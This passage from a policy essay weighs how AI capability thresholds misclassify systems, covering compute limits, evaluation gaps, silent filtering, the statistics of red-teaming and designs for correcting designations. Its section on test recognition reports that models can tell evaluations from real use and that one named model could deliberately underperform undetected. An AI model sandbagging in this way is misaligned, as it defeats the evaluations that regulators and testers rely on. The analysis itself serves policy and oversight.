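Flat bans and case-by-case review both do badly if the dangerous-capability threshold covers the wrong systems. Some error is unavoidable because most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a single line, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that current thresholds can err badly in both directions.

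Limits on training computation were meant to avoid difficult capability tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* why these limits now work less well. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little training computation to fall under California's SB 1047. Models of this type also improve when they have more time to work on a problem, so a system can become more dangerous without further training. A fixed limit will also cover more ordinary models as computation gets cheaper.

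Even measuring the computation is difficult. A training run may crash and restart, or a developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and lawmakers have to decide whether that computation counts. Developers could exploit unclear rules to stay just below the threshold.

#### Harmless systems above the line

A threshold defined by capability will catch harmless systems if officials apply it whenever they can't rule out danger. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 although it hadn't established that the model needed them. That was a reasonable precaution for a company to take with its own product, but under a statutory ban the same reasoning would make the model illegal.

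The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether chemical and biological tests overestimate or underestimate risk. Studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and they face legal and ethical limits. Most evaluations examine a single tool, but an attacker might combine several. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system's ability to complete a task is weak evidence of when it would attempt it. It also warns that a gap in the tests doesn't prove that a system has a dangerous ability the tests missed.

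#### Dangerous systems below the line

Testers often miss an ability because they don't give the model enough help. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a finding by the evaluation group Apollo Research that models that fail a plain test often succeed when given tools or better instructions. A low score may therefore result more from the test set-up than from the model's limits.

Filters can also mislead testers by making a model look safer without removing any of its underlying ability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that providers' rates of silent filtering ranged from zero to 78.6 percent across 12 models. An authority that tests only the filtered product may clear a model that becomes dangerous when a thief runs it without the filter.

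The number of tests also limits how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind, which Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either one prompt in 100 or one in 200. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise about 14-fold. If the two possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result raises the odds by only 30 percent.

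This calculation shows that the cost model's starting values are optimistic. They imply that a sound application is 16 times as likely to pass as an unsound one (80 percent against 5 percent). A clean result on 520 prompts separates sound from unsound applications almost that well for the more common harm, but far less well for the rarer one. If reviewers had only the weaker evidence and still approved 80 percent of sound applications, they would also approve about 62 percent of unsound ones, and the break-even harm would fall from $3 billion to about $240 million.

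Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team gets harmful output from 90 percent of dangerous models and only 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attempt by that team raises the odds that a model is safe ninefold, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at the one-in-1,000 rate. If a team gets harmful output from 90 percent of both kinds, its failures provide no evidence. Authorities should therefore judge testers by how well they separate dangerous models from safe ones, not by how many models they get harmful output from.

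#### Systems that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when OpenAI's testers pushed it to.

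Adding more prompts doesn't solve this problem. Kaur argues that if a model adopts one strategy for the whole test, its answers are no longer independent evidence, and 10,000 of them may reveal little more than that strategy. An authority would need other kinds of evidence, such as inspection of the model's internal workings or records of real use under close monitoring.

### Correcting a designation

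A developer whose harmless system is wrongly banned may ask for an exception when the classification should be corrected instead. Suppose an authority tests 100 systems, ten of them dangerous, and the test flags 80 percent of the dangerous systems and 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average, the authority bans eight dangerous systems and nine harmless ones. Users of the harmless systems, which make up more than half of those banned, shouldn't have to prove an overriding benefit to get them back.

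The two requests differ in who must prove what. In *Allowing for Exceptions*, Luís Duarte d'Almeida distinguishes a rule from an exception by the burden of proof. The regulator must show that the rule applies, and the person seeking an exception must show that the exception applies. On that view, an authority defending a designation should have to show that the system is above the threshold, and the hospitals would have to prove the benefit only if the authority succeeded.

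The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether the danger had been assessed correctly, since Anthropic argued that the danger was small, not that the model's benefits outweighed it. With a formal procedure for correcting such assessments, the company could have asked for an independent test and a decision within days.

An authority should correct a designation if the original test was faulty or if the developer has since removed the dangerous capability. It might also correct the designation if anyone can download an equally capable model, unless the authority can act against that model too.

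Developers could also challenge the criteria before the authority applies them to anyone. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) predicts that American criteria for certifying and restricting AI models would count as substantive rules, which an agency must normally publish for comment. But the exceptions for military matters, foreign affairs and emergencies could easily apply to AI, so the public might get no chance to comment on the most important criteria.

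Correcting mistaken designations can introduce new errors. If the authority gives all 17 designated systems a second, independent test of the same accuracy and releases those that pass, it will release about eight of the nine harmless systems and between one and two of the eight dangerous ones. Those dangerous systems would then be legal for every user and purpose, whereas a mistaken licence covers one applicant and comes with conditions. An authority should therefore require stronger evidence to lift a designation than to approve a single closely monitored use. It should also retest systems it cleared earlier, because new tools can make them dangerous.

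Correcting the test's errors would greatly reduce the need for exceptions, but it wouldn't help the hospitals, because their agent can design toxins and even a perfect test would put it above the threshold.

### Mixed designs

A legislature can use a flat rule for the decisions that reviewers make badly and leave the rest to review.

| Design | What the law settles in advance | What it leaves to review | Main weakness |
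|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on building, review of use | Nobody may build a new system above the threshold | Each use of an existing barred system | Existing systems age, and the line between using and building is unclear |
| Two thresholds | Systems above the upper line are barred and those below the lower line are free | Systems in between | Officials have to measure two lines |
| Duties on large developers, plus a ban | Big developers must report and test | Which of their systems to designate | Small specialised developers escape the duties |
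| Ban that expires unless renewed | An end date | Whether the danger still justifies the ban | The ban may lapse through deadlock |
| Designation that expires unless retested | A date for the next test | Whether the system is still above the threshold | The authority may lack the staff to test in time |

Banning the building of new systems while reviewing uses of existing ones suits loss-of-control risk fairly well. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, so reviewers would have little evidence about a proposed system and more about an existing one. The hospitals could apply to use their agent in this outbreak, but the company couldn't train a better one for the next. The law would also have to define what counts as building a new system. Carpenter and Ezell note that even small changes to a model can alter its risk, so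 a company could turn a reviewed system into a new one through a series of minor updates.

The cost model implies two thresholds of expected harm, with unrestricted use favoured below the lower one, case-by-case review between them and a flat ban above the upper one. Nobody can observe expected harm directly, so the authority would have to rely on test results, and errors would be most serious near the upper threshold. The authority could set that threshold below the break-even level as a safety margin, but it would then ban some sound uses.

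Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation mainly on the developer rather than the model, for instance by covering companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research. This would let officials see a large company's unreleased systems and internal tests, which would help them designate the right systems. But it would do little about a small biomedical company with a dangerous protein model, so the ban itself would still have to apply to everyone.

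An expiry date forces lawmakers to look at the evidence again, but letting a permission lapse has a different effect from letting a ban lapse. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes approvals for AI systems that end on a fixed date, when an alarm goes off, or when someone changes the model, its tools or its instructions, after which a fallback takes over. If officials forget to renew such an approval, the hospitals go back to the lawful design tools, whereas everyone can use the dangerous system if a legislature forgets to renew a ban.

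Temporary bans in the United States have both lapsed and become permanent. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it let the ban lapse in 2004. The DEA's temporary ban on fentanyl-related substances began in 2018, and Congress extended it repeatedly until the HALT Fentanyl Act made it permanent. If an AI ban had a 10 percent chance of lapsing each time it came up for renewal, it would have a 34 percent chance of lapsing within four renewals.

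A safer design would keep the ban permanent but let each system's designation expire. The authority would have to retest a barred system every year or explain publicly why it couldn't. If the authority missed the date, the system could stay barred for a further 60 days while a court or an outside laboratory took over the test. Developers would get regular chances to correct a mistake, and a dangerous system wouldn't become legal just because the testing office was too busy to retest it on time.
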